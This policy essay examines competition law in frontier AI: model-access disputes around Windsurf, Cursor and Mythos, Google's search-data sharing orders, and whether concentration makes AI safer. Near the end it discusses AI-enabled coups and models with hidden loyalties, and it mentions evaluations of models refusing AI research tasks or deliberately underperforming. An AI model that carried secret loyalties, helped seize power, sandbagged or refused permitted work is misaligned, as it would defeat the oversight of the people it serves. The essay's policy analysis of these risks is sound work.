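An American court would probably apply the test that a federal judge drew from *Aspen* in *FTC v. Facebook* (2021). As Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* sets it out, the monopolist must have ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement with a rival while still selling the same product to similar customers. It must also have given up short-term profit to do so, and the "only conceivable rationale" must be to harm competition.

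Windsurf could easily show that Anthropic used to supply it and still supplied companies like Cursor. It would have trouble showing that Anthropic gave up any profit, because if computing power was scarce, Anthropic could sell Windsurf's share to someone else at the same price. Kaplan's main reason helps Anthropic less, because the larger ski company in *Aspen* also refused to sell to a competitor. But under the *Facebook* test one credible business reason is enough, and the shortage was probably real.

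In the EU, Windsurf could rely on the Android Auto judgment, under which a rival need not prove that access is indispensable if the owner built the platform for others to use, as is clearly true of an API. The shortage would also be a weaker defence, since Anthropic would have to explain why Windsurf lost nearly all its access while similar customers kept theirs. Anthropic could not easily rely on the case that allowed BP to favour its regular customers during the oil crisis, because Windsurf was a regular customer.

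The European claim therefore looks good on every element except dominance. An authority might define a narrow market for models that write code, where Fideres reports that Anthropic leads. It would then have to show that OpenAI's and Google's models were not adequate substitutes for Windsurf and its competitors. A notice requirement might have helped Windsurf more than a lawsuit. Google must give websites 30 business days' notice before certain ranking changes, and the same notice would have given Windsurf six weeks to find another supplier.

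### Using a model's answers to train a competitor

Developers commonly let customers use a model but forbid them to train a competing model on its answers. They want to prevent distillation, in which a company collects many answers from someone else's model and trains its own to imitate them. The new model can pick up some of the original's abilities without its developer seeing the original's weights or training data.

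Fear of distillation led to a dispute this year over Cursor, the coding assistant that had kept its access to Claude when Windsurf lost it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would not supply its next model, Astra, at all. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. It says that Twitter broke a contract after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Musk admitted under oath this year that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

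Nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). But Cursor's customers generate a large stream of answers to programming problems, which would be valuable for training xAI's Grok.

A rival that asked a court for the right to distil a model would face the objection that forced sharing discourages investment. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training, and a rival can reproduce most of the model's abilities by buying $20 million worth of answers. The developer would need 50 such customers to recover its costs, and each would then be selling a similar model. In Hovenkamp's terms, the developer's ban on distillation protects the product it invested in, not a position in a second market, so a court should be reluctant to lift the ban.

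The claim would be stronger against a clause that forbids customers from building any competing product. General-purpose models compete with a great deal of software, so a broad clause could stop a customer from using Claude to write a coding assistant. In August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had breached terms of this kind by using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI had therefore kept its access for two months after Kaplan called the idea of selling to it odd. Hetzscholdt's *AI providers have already used their control over access* (2026), an article with ChatGPT's byline, points out that a start-up has to guess what its supplier will treat as copying rather than ordinary comparison. A ban on training with the model's answers would protect the developer's investment nearly as well and leave customers free to compete in other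 ways.

European authorities could challenge the broad clause as an unfair term if the developer was dominant. They could also use Article 101, the EU's ban on agreements that restrict competition. It covers contracts between suppliers and customers and doesn't require dominance, but authorities would still have to show that the clause had an appreciable effect on competition.

OpenAI's refusal to supply Cursor is easier to defend than Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf. OpenAI gave eleven weeks' notice, the longest its contract provided for, and could point to past breaches by companies that SpaceX now owns. IDC reports that programmers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. This gives OpenAI a contract with each of them and should make copying easier to trace. The refusal may also do Cursor only modest harm, since its co-founder Michael Truell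 put OpenAI's models at only 5% of its AI traffic (Hart 2026, *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*).

However, OpenAI also had a commercial motive. It sells its own coding assistant, Codex, and IDC thinks the withdrawal will strengthen Codex at Cursor's expense. Anthropic stopped supplying Windsurf because of an expected purchase that never happened, but it still supplies Cursor, which SpaceX has bought. IDC suggests that Anthropic may be protecting its access to SpaceX's computing power. If so, a start-up's access to a model may depend on what the start-up's owner can offer in return.

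European customers can't expect much help from the EU's rules on switching cloud providers. The rules protect customers who leave a provider, but not customers whose provider drops them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*).

### Models that developers hold back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, who were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. The AI company WaveSpeed lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the first partners, along with more than 40 other organisations.

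In June Anthropic expanded the project to around 200 organisations in over 15 countries and said that each would have to meet its security requirements (quoted in 9to5Mac, 2026). About a week later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks dangerous requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology (The Straits Times, *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology*, 2026). Anthropic has limited later Mythos models to a small group of vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

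If Anthropic had kept Mythos to itself, rivals would have had almost no claim. In the United States, the *Facebook* court considered it plainly lawful for a firm to refuse access to rivals it had never dealt with. In the EU, the Android Auto judgment would not apply to a model that the developer built only for itself. A rival would have to meet the stricter *Bronner* test, which would require showing that even a company as large as Anthropic could not build a substitute. That would be very hard while other developers release comparable models within months.

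Supplying a model to some outsiders gives the others a better argument for access. A small security company could argue that Anthropic had built Mythos for third parties, since CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had access, and that lacking access was losing it customers. It could also claim that Anthropic treated equivalent customers differently. Anthropic would reply that it had offered the model for a specific purpose to organisations it had checked. It had also said that it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped to eventually offer models of the same class widely. A court could reasonably side with either, but it would not decide quickly. The Commission took almost eight months to impose its interim order over WhatsApp, whereas the public got Fable 5 two months after the Mythos announcement.

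Anthropic has since restricted access to its models further. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several voluntary precautions. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its "misuse classifiers", which detect dangerous requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

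A rival could hardly call a general pause discriminatory, because it would be in the same position as every other customer. But if some partners already have the model, a pause prolongs their advantage and gives the developer more reason to explain how it chose them.

### The weights themselves

A claim to a developer's weights would be the weakest. Most leading developers have never offered their weights to rivals, so an American court would have no earlier arrangement to restore. In the EU, the weights are probably protected as intellectual property or trade secrets, so a rival would usually need to offer something new as well as meet the other *Bronner* conditions. Even if the rival succeeded, an order for API access would normally be enough to let it compete. A court can also cancel API access if the order proves to be a mistake, but it can't recall copies of the weights.

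A cloud company might have a slightly better claim, because some developers already let selected clouds run their models and have a price list for it. Windsurf could hope to get Claude through one of these clouds. A smaller cloud could ask to run a model on the same terms as Amazon. But each additional data centre is another place from which someone could steal the weights, so the developer could refuse any cloud with weaker security. To defend a refusal, it would need to show that it had inspected the smaller cloud's security and held Amazon to the same standard.

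### Testing a security defence

As models become more capable, security is likely to be a developer's main defence for refusing access. This defence may fail in Europe, because the Android Auto judgment and *Hilti* leave it doubtful that a firm may refuse access to protect the public. A competition authority would still be reckless to ignore evidence that a model could help someone break into a hospital's computers.

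The evidence should show how much danger the refusal prevents, given what people can already do with other models. For Mythos, this evidence was unusually strong. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, reports in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison thought the restrictions sounded necessary. Software companies could check the flaws themselves rather than having to trust a general warning about misuse.

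It also matters whether a narrower restriction would work. Once Anthropic was satisfied with Fable 5's safeguards, it could no longer cite hacking as a reason to refuse a rival ordinary access to that version. A developer could still withhold the unrestricted version or require customers to accept monitoring. A developer that calls a restriction temporary should say what result would end it. A promise to release a model when its classifiers pass a particular test is much easier to check than a promise to release it when they are good enough.

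Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. Giving up short-term profit is part of the American test for an illegal refusal to deal, so an antitrust lawyer might be suspicious of losses that people often take as proof of a developer's sincerity. A general pause differs from such a refusal because it cuts off everybody, and the developer loses all of those sales. If the developer refuses only one competitor, it loses a single customer and may win that customer's business for its own product.

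Even a general pause may cost a developer less than it seems. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning Amodei announced its latest precautions, including a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but an authority shouldn't assume that caution always loses a developer money.

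A better test is whether the developer applies the restriction to itself. According to the article Hetzscholdt published, Anthropic deliberately limited how much Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 improved at the kinds of research that could most directly speed up frontier AI, such as making software for AI chips run faster. Anthropic gave safety as the reason. The limit also makes the models less useful to anyone trying to catch up with Anthropic, even if they pay the same price and get the same service as other customers. The safety explanation is convincing if Anthropic's own researchers work under the same limit, but if they have a model without it, Anthropic would need to explain why the danger comes only from other people's research.

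### Who should judge, and who gets in?

Competition authorities don't have the expertise to test a frontier model, and the developer has an interest in the result. Government testers and independent evaluators are better placed. The UK's AI Security Institute was among the organisations that tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found that models often refused a handful of AI research tasks. It found no meaningful signs that models were deliberately doing the tasks badly, but acknowledged that its methods could miss sophisticated cases. An authority could ask one of these organisations, or a similar one, to examine the evidence in confidence, but the developer would still have to prove its case.

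Government decisions to restrict access can also be hard to question. On 12 June, within days of Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. A customer refused access by Anthropic might want the same kind of explanation. Anthropic believed that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. The government later lifted the restrictions.

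Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous releases through a well-defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, supports giving them this power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is immature. Lifland still prefers a flawed government decision to letting companies weigh the risks of their own products.

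A selective release isn't in itself evidence of bad faith. If a model can find flaws in every major operating system, it makes sense to give it first to the people who repair operating systems. This explanation fits Anthropic's list of partners fairly well, which included Google, one of the company's main competitors in AI. But the release also gave some large companies an advantage over smaller ones in the same business. The developer can reduce this problem by publishing its criteria, telling rejected applicants which ones they failed, and limiting partners to defensive work. If a partner uses the model to develop unrelated products, security no longer explains all of its advantage.

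The best argument for trusting developers is that a developer that wrongly refuses access may set a rival back a few months, while an authority that wrongly forces access may give criminals a tool that nobody can take back. Strict rules might also discourage selective releases. If giving Mythos to 50 organisations creates a duty to supply a fifty-first, a cautious lawyer will advise the developer to give it to none, and the flaws will remain unrepaired.

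On the other hand, a lead of a few months can matter a great deal, particularly to a developer using a withheld model to build its next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei saying that leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart." Every strong model will also be dangerous in some way, so an authority that always accepted a security defence would end up allowing every refusal to supply one. The Windsurf dispute shows that developers do cut customers off for commercial reasons, since Kaplan's explanation had nothing to do with safety.

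It seems most sensible for competition authorities to defer to a developer that temporarily withholds a model from everyone, but not to one that refuses to sell a competitor what it sells to similar customers. Authorities are poorly equipped to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, but they routinely compare how a company treats different customers.

### Treating models like utilities

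Lawmakers could regulate model developers roughly as they have regulated railways, telephone companies and electricity suppliers, instead of judging refusals one at a time. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue for this in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* because they think several layers of the AI industry are highly concentrated. In an earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they warned that this concentration could distort markets, hamper innovation, harm users and threaten national security.

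Two of their tools would have changed the coding disputes. Under a non-discrimination rule, a developer would have to serve similar customers on similar terms, so Anthropic could not have dropped Windsurf because of who might buy it. Structural separation would stop a company in one layer from owning businesses in another. If it separated models from applications, OpenAI could not have tried to buy Windsurf, SpaceX could not own both Grok and Cursor, and Anthropic would not have its own coding product, Claude Code, to protect. Customers would not have to prove dominance or bad motives.

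But separation would also break up products that people like. ChatGPT is an application built on OpenAI's own models, so a strict rule would force OpenAI to give up one or the other. Developers also improve models and applications by designing them together. IDC expects coding tools to compete increasingly as combinations of model and application, like Codex and Claude Code. A milder rule could let a developer keep its applications but make it run them as a separate business that buys access to the model at the public price. Regulators would then have to check that the developer wasn't secretly giving its own business faster service.

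AI may also be changing too quickly for this kind of regulation. Railway tracks can stay useful for decades, but a model can fall behind in months. DeepSeek's low-cost success, which Sitaraman describes in a later article, *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, makes it harder to argue that the leading models are bottlenecks like the bridges at St Louis. The proposal is more persuasive for chips and cloud computing, where the leaders have changed much less.

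A duty to serve everyone could be dangerous if it forced a developer to supply customers it had not checked. Utilities handle a similar problem with safety rules. An electricity company can refuse to connect a house with dangerous wiring, but it can't invent a new standard for a customer it dislikes. A regulator could likewise set the security conditions for access to powerful models. That would make it harder for a developer to use safety as a pretext for refusing access, provided the regulator could update the conditions as quickly as the models changed.

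Neither a non-discrimination rule nor structural separation would necessarily give rivals access to a model that its developer withholds. A non-discrimination rule applies once a developer offers a service, so it might encourage developers to keep their best models for themselves. Structural separation would weaken that incentive, because the developer would have no applications of its own to favour, but the developer could still withhold a model and use it to build the next one.

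## Could rivals win access to data?

Rivals have already won orders for one valuable kind of data, Google's records of what people search for and which results they click. An American judge ordered Google to share them in September 2025, and the European Commission did the same in July 2026. Google is appealing against both orders. Neither order gives an AI developer the text it needs to train a frontier model, though it can get most of that elsewhere. The orders also don't cover the conversations people have had with a competitor's assistant, which the developer has no other way to get.

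### What rivals can replace

Public web text is the easiest data to replace, because anyone can write a crawler, a program that collects it. But PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, reports that many large sites admit only a few crawlers to save bandwidth, while nearly all admit Google's.

Developers can also buy licences for content such as a newspaper's archive. The owner usually has good reason to license it to several developers. If one obtained an exclusive licence, a competition authority could challenge it like any other exclusive contract, without having to design a system for sharing data.

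A search engine also needs an index, a catalogue of web pages that it can search quickly. Building one is expensive, but two small European search engines, Ecosia and Qwant, have built one together. Ecosia began using it to serve results in France in August 2025.

Click records are much harder to replace, because a company gets them only by having many users. They can help a search engine determine whether someone who types "jaguar" wants the animal or the car. Having many users matters most for unusual queries. Google has about 90% of searches worldwide and Microsoft's Bing about 5%, so if Google gets an obscure question from 36 people a year, Bing might get it from only two, which is too few to learn much from.

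Only the company that runs an AI assistant has a user's history with that assistant. After two years of conversations, the assistant may have learned that the user teaches chemistry, is allergic to nuts and dislikes long answers. A rival can't buy or recreate this history, but the user may be able to give the rival a copy.

### The American order

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, held that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, mainly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The order to share data is a remedy for that violation, so rivals didn't have to prove that the data was an essential facility or that Google had once supplied it to them.

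Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share data with "qualified competitors". They can get a single snapshot of part of Google's index, including the addresses of web pages and when Google last visited them. They can also get the user data behind Glue, which logs queries and how people respond to the results, and RankEmbed, a model that helps rank pages. Google keeps its algorithms and its advertising data. It can charge only the marginal cost of supplying the data. It must also sell search results to these competitors while they develop their own search technology.

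To qualify, a company must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to US national security and show that it plans to invest in competing with Google in search or search advertising. The government decides who qualifies, with advice from a committee of technical experts. The committee also advises on how Google should protect searchers' privacy before it hands over the user data.

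AI developers can qualify for access. Mehta saw them as better placed to challenge Google than almost any traditional search company had been in decades. OpenAI could presumably qualify because ChatGPT searches the web, but a developer with no plans to compete in search could not.

The remedies last six years. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to pause the data sharing in the meantime. The government cross-appealed in February. According to PPC Land, Google was still pursuing its appeal after the Commission published its reasoning in the European case.

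### The European order

Since March 2024, Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act has required Google to share search data with other search engines on fair terms, after anonymising searchers' personal data. The Commission didn't need to find that Google had broken the law for this duty to apply. Google offered a dataset, but only one company licensed it, and that company bought only a small sample.

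The Commission opened proceedings on 27 January 2026 to specify what Google had to do, and adopted its decision on 16 July. The binding decision requires Google to start sharing the data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The new terms differ from Google's offer in almost every respect.

| | Google's offer | Commission's order |
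|---|---|---|
| Different queries removed for privacy | 90 to 100% | 10 to 20% |
| Form of the data | Quarterly totals | Individual records, sent daily |
| Age of the data on arrival | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
| Longest period of access | Three years | Five years |
| Price | €1.50 to €9 per thousand queries | Cost of sharing plus a limited return |
| AI chatbots with search | Excluded | Included |

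The biggest problem with Google's offer was how it anonymised queries. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This removed nearly all unusual queries, which are the ones small search engines most need.

The Commission's method is based on the parts of a query instead. Google can keep "bus from dundrum to red cow" in the dataset if more than 50 signed-in users have used each word, even if only one person has typed the whole phrase. It must remove account names, exact times and unusually long queries, and put each searcher in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, language and type of device.

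Recipients must keep the data separate from their other data, delete it after 13 months and pass independent audits. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* limits applicants to companies that offer a search service in the EU and have had at least 50,000 monthly users there over the past year. They must also have operated there for two years or, if newer, have raised more than €50 million. Google can ask the Commission for permission to refuse a company on public security grounds.

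Google argued that chatbots were virtual assistants and so had no right to the data. The Commission replied that a chatbot's search function finds and ranks pages as a search engine does. The Commission could still classify ChatGPT as a virtual assistant later, since one product can contain several services. The order covers queries in Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the Commission has left the terms for Gemini's data to later talks.

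Google may add a margin to the price for a company that operates on a very large scale, which would probably include OpenAI. This avoids one weakness of the Commission's WhatsApp order, which gave the largest AI companies the same free access as start-ups.

### Google's objections

Google appealed on 29 September 2026, and The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google also asked the EU court to suspend the order. Google's main objection is privacy. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said unfamiliar companies would see Europeans' private searches without adequate anonymisation or consent, and that this would also endanger trade secrets and national security (AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026)).

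Google said in April that its security team had needed less than two hours to link queries to named people under the Commission's draft rules. The Commission answered that Google had picked the worst cases and tested them without the security controls that recipients must use. It then tightened the rules, raising the minimum group size from 50 to 1,000. When the Commission's own experts tried to link separate queries from the same person, they succeeded about half the time with very similar queries in a group of 5,000 (their report at first gave the figure as 20%). They did little better than chance with unrelated queries, which matter more because linking them builds a picture of someone's life.

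The remaining risk seems small but not negligible. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, wrote to the Commission about the April draft. Talus (2026) urged the Commission to monitor closely how the measures worked in practice and warned that they might not be enough to anonymise data in other cases. The rules also protect only the person who searches. If someone looks up a neighbour by name, the neighbour's name can stay in the data, although ordinary data protection law still applies to it.

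Google also objects that the order expropriates its investment, because rivals could study its results and copy its algorithms. This is weaker than the same objection to sharing a model, because Google collects click records while running a profitable service and would surely keep doing so if it had to share some of them. The order also bans recipients from systematically replicating Google's results, though a rival that learns which pages Google's users like will inevitably show many of the same ones.

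### Is data a barrier to entry?

*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that fears of data shutting out new competitors are overblown. Developers can collect public text, license private collections or buy data from brokers, and investors will fund them if the business looks promising. Google and Meta had far more user data than OpenAI, yet OpenAI took the lead in chatbots.

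The paper also predicts that developers will need less data. Specialised models depend more on suitable data than on large quantities of it. A facial recognition system for a large American city, for example, will work better if it learns from 100,000 varied faces than from a million faces of one race or gender. Developers can also make synthetic data, which imitates the features of a real dataset.

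This argument is largely convincing for the data used to train general-purpose models. The paper goes too far in stating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 entirely on public web data, since OpenAI's technical report also mentions licensed data. But rivals can buy licences too, so this doesn't weaken the argument much.

The argument is weaker for click records. To imitate a dataset, a developer needs a sample of it. In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid this by generating problems and checking the answers automatically, but no program can check whether a user found a search result useful. Nor can a start-up buy years of clicks from users it never had, however much money it raises. According to Mehta's judgment, Google trained RankEmbed on about a hundredth of the data it had used for earlier ranking models and got better results. That supports the view that quantity matters less than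 it used to, but the smaller dataset still came partly from Google's own search logs.

Specialisation can also make a particular dataset harder to do without. A company building a model to read medical scans may need the records of a few large hospital groups, which even a huge collection of web pages can't replace.

The Mercatus Center would rely on existing American antitrust law, partly because it fears that a general duty to share data would discourage companies from building new platforms. Existing law can produce a data-sharing order, as the Google case shows, but Mehta ordered that remedy almost five years after the Justice Department sued in October 2020.

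Meyers and Bourreau agree that several barriers to entry in AI have proved lower than authorities feared, but they name a user's history with a service as a possible chokepoint where regulators may need to intervene. Both can be true because plentiful training data doesn't help a developer win over users who are reluctant to switch to an assistant that has none of their history.

### Taking a history to another assistant

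An essential-facilities claim would be a poor way to deal with this problem. A rival would have to show that the assistant's owner was dominant and, in the EU, that it couldn't compete without users' conversation histories. It can compete without them, though less well. Even if it won, a court would have to decide whether to hand over millions of private conversations, which are far more revealing than single search queries and much harder to anonymise.

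Portability, which lets people take their own data elsewhere, avoids most of these difficulties. The user decides whether to move the data, so nobody has to prove dominance or anonymise anything. The original company keeps its copy and loses only exclusive access. Alphabet (2025) itself told the Commission that better portability tools make it easier for developers to build competing services.

People in the EU already have a right to data portability under the General Data Protection Regulation. They can ask any company, whatever its size, for the personal data they have provided, in a format that another company's computers can read. The right should cover what a user typed to an AI assistant, but probably not what the assistant inferred from it, such as a note that the user dislikes long answers. A new assistant could often draw the same conclusions from the conversations.

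The right has practical limits. The company has a month to provide a download, which is out of date as soon as the user has another conversation. The Digital Markets Act's right to real-time portability would apply only if the Commission designated the assistant. Each person also has to request their own data, as under the British rule on search histories, and many won't bother. At work, the employer may control the conversation history. A thief who got into someone's account could request years of private conversations at once, so companies need to check who is asking.

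### What search data does for a frontier model

An AI assistant has to look up anything that happened after its model was trained. According to PPC Land, the Commission thinks that ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant use innovative models, but that Google's chatbots are better at finding things on the web because of Google's search data. Developers without good search technology have to buy results from a company that has it. That became more expensive in August 2025, when Microsoft withdrew its service for selling Bing's results and offered a replacement costing 40 to 483% more. Shared search data should eventually make these developers less dependent on such suppliers.

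There is much less evidence that search data helps train a more capable model. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google without its click records, so the records can't be necessary. They might still help, for instance by showing what people want from an answer. But the Commission's argument about AI concerns finding and ranking web pages, and its order bans recipients from using the data to train general-purpose models.

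That ban may be hard to enforce in borderline cases. Recipients can use the data to improve a chatbot's ability to search, and the rules let them fine-tune chatbot models if they first test that the models don't reveal users' data. A developer could fine-tune a model to search better, then use its outputs to train its next general-purpose model. The search data would have contributed to the new model indirectly, and an auditor who examined only the original dataset might not notice.

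The orders will therefore probably help several companies offer a more useful assistant, but do little to change which of them can build the most capable model. A frontier developer may learn more from records of its own models attempting long tasks, including failed attempts, and neither order covers those records.

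## Would less concentration make frontier AI safer?

Less concentration would probably make frontier AI safer if it gave customers and governments more suppliers, but more dangerous if it added developers who race to build the strongest models or who can't keep those models secure. Some competition law remedies would mainly do one of these things, and a few would do both.

### What a few companies could do with their power

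The most serious danger of concentration is that someone uses AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that anyone trying to take over a country has always needed many people to help, including soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries. Coups have failed because these people refused. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might not need them. That group could be a developer's executives, a head of state or military officers, so putting the developer under government control would not remove the danger.

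Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI systems that obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties that inspectors miss, and exclusive access to abilities such as hacking and military planning. Dispersing capability helps most with exclusive access, because other organisations with similar models could notice an attempt to misuse these abilities and resist it. It helps less with secret loyalties, because someone could hide one in any developer's model, and inspectors have more models to check when there are more developers.

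A less dramatic worry is that many organisations will depend on the same model and fail together. When the US government's order in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, customers who could switch to another developer had much less to lose. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the episode showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty, according to MLex (2026). More competition would help Europe achieve that only if it produced suppliers outside the United States, since the US government can give the same order to five domestic companies as to one. Developers that rent computing power from the same cloud company can also fail together.

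Concentration may also give companies influence over the people who regulate them. In September, UN secretary-general António Guterres warned of "an extraordinary transfer of power away from governments" to a few corporations and individuals (Hendrix 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). A week later, Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The six companies will meet regularly to set safety standards. They know more about the subject than almost anyone else, but they could write standards that suit themselves and burden smaller rivals. The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* warns that AI agents could concentrate political as well as market power in a few companies.

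Ribera sees competition as a way to reduce AI's risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In a speech at Fordham's annual competition conference in New York on 17 September 2026, she said a key aim of her enforcement had been to stop large technology companies from "leveraging their dominance of the past into AI". An extract of the speech appears on a European Commission page.

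This view is convincing for dependence and political influence, where having alternatives is most of the solution. It is less convincing for accidents, because making Meta admit rival assistants to WhatsApp doesn't make those assistants easier to control. Ribera doesn't rely on competition alone. laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026) reports that three days before the speech she defended regulation as a way to find problems with AI quickly. Her superior, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, called for pacing the development of frontier models the day before Ribera spoke, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). That goal is in tension with fierce competition.

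### Why more developers could be worse

If one developer cuts its safety work to release a model sooner, its rivals face pressure to do the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of research on AI dangers, describes how this can leave every company spending less on safety than it would like, without any of them gaining a lead. It also notes that competition between social media companies did not stop the spread of addictive recommendation algorithms. Companies compete on what their customers notice and pay for, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it.

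More developers also mean more places from which a dangerous model can escape. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance each year (an invented figure) of having its best model's weights stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 6% with three developers and about 18% with ten. The extra developers add less risk if one attack would work against all of them, but thieves can also choose the developer with the weakest security.

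A few developers are easier to supervise than many. A government with 30 people qualified to test frontier models could send ten to each of three companies, but only three to each of ten. Aguirre adds that a concentrated industry may find it easier to agree on safety standards, and that companies working at several layers of the supply chain may be better able to meet strict security rules. However, such companies can be harder to monitor. When a developer rents chips from a separate cloud company, both know about a large training run, and the government can ask either.

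Supervising a company also requires the power to punish it, and concentration may weaken that power even though it makes inspection easier. If half a country's hospitals used one model, a regulator that found a serious fault might hesitate to suspend it. If the hospitals had four or five good alternatives, the regulator could suspend the model without closing wards.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of the worry about racing, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions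 the losing teams took.

The outcome depends on three numbers:

- n is the number of teams.
- μ is how much capability matters compared with precautions. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so when μ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.
- e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, it doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

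Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting an equally careful rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it was already going to win with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

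se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

The probability of disaster is therefore

P = 1 − μ/(en)

as long as μ is less than en. If μ is larger than that, every team chooses complete safety and P is zero.

With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the probability of disaster is 50%. Adding a third team raises that probability to 67%. The risk rises because each team is now less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while a small increase in speed still improves its chances of winning as much as before.

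The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Teams know no capabilities, e = 1 | Teams know no capabilities, e = 0.5 | Teams know all capabilities, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 91% |

Halving the enmity between teams eliminates the risk when there are two teams, but helps less when there are ten. Risk increases when teams know each other's capabilities, because the leading team can then see how close its nearest rival is, and it takes full precautions only if its lead is large enough. That lead is usually smaller when there are more teams.

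Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger, though. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', weak teams take the biggest risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. When μ is 5 and e is 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula for this case gives a 3% probability of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five. When μ is 1, the probability rises from 56% to 72%. Extra teams are therefore least harmful when skill matters much more than cutting corners.

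### What the model leaves out

In the model, precautions only slow a team down, but real customers sometimes pay for them. For example, a bank will prefer an AI system that doesn't reveal its clients' accounts. In the model, the first team to finish also wins the whole prize, whereas the developer with the second-best AI system today can still earn billions. Both assumptions may make racing look more attractive than it is.

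The model also assumes that once one team has won, the others can't cause a disaster. This understates the danger of having many teams, because it leaves out the possibility of thieves stealing weights from a losing team. And n counts only teams capable of building the most powerful AI. A hundred new companies selling applications built on Claude would make the software market more competitive without changing n.

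The largest omission is the danger of a coup. If the winner's AI works perfectly and the winner uses it to take over the country, this counts as a success in the model. Suppose we add a chance that the winner abuses its power, and treat such abuse as equal to a disaster. In the first column of the table, going from five teams to two raises the chance of avoiding a disaster from 20% to 50%. Even if the winner among five teams would never abuse its power, two teams would still be better unless the chance of abuse by their winner was above 60%.

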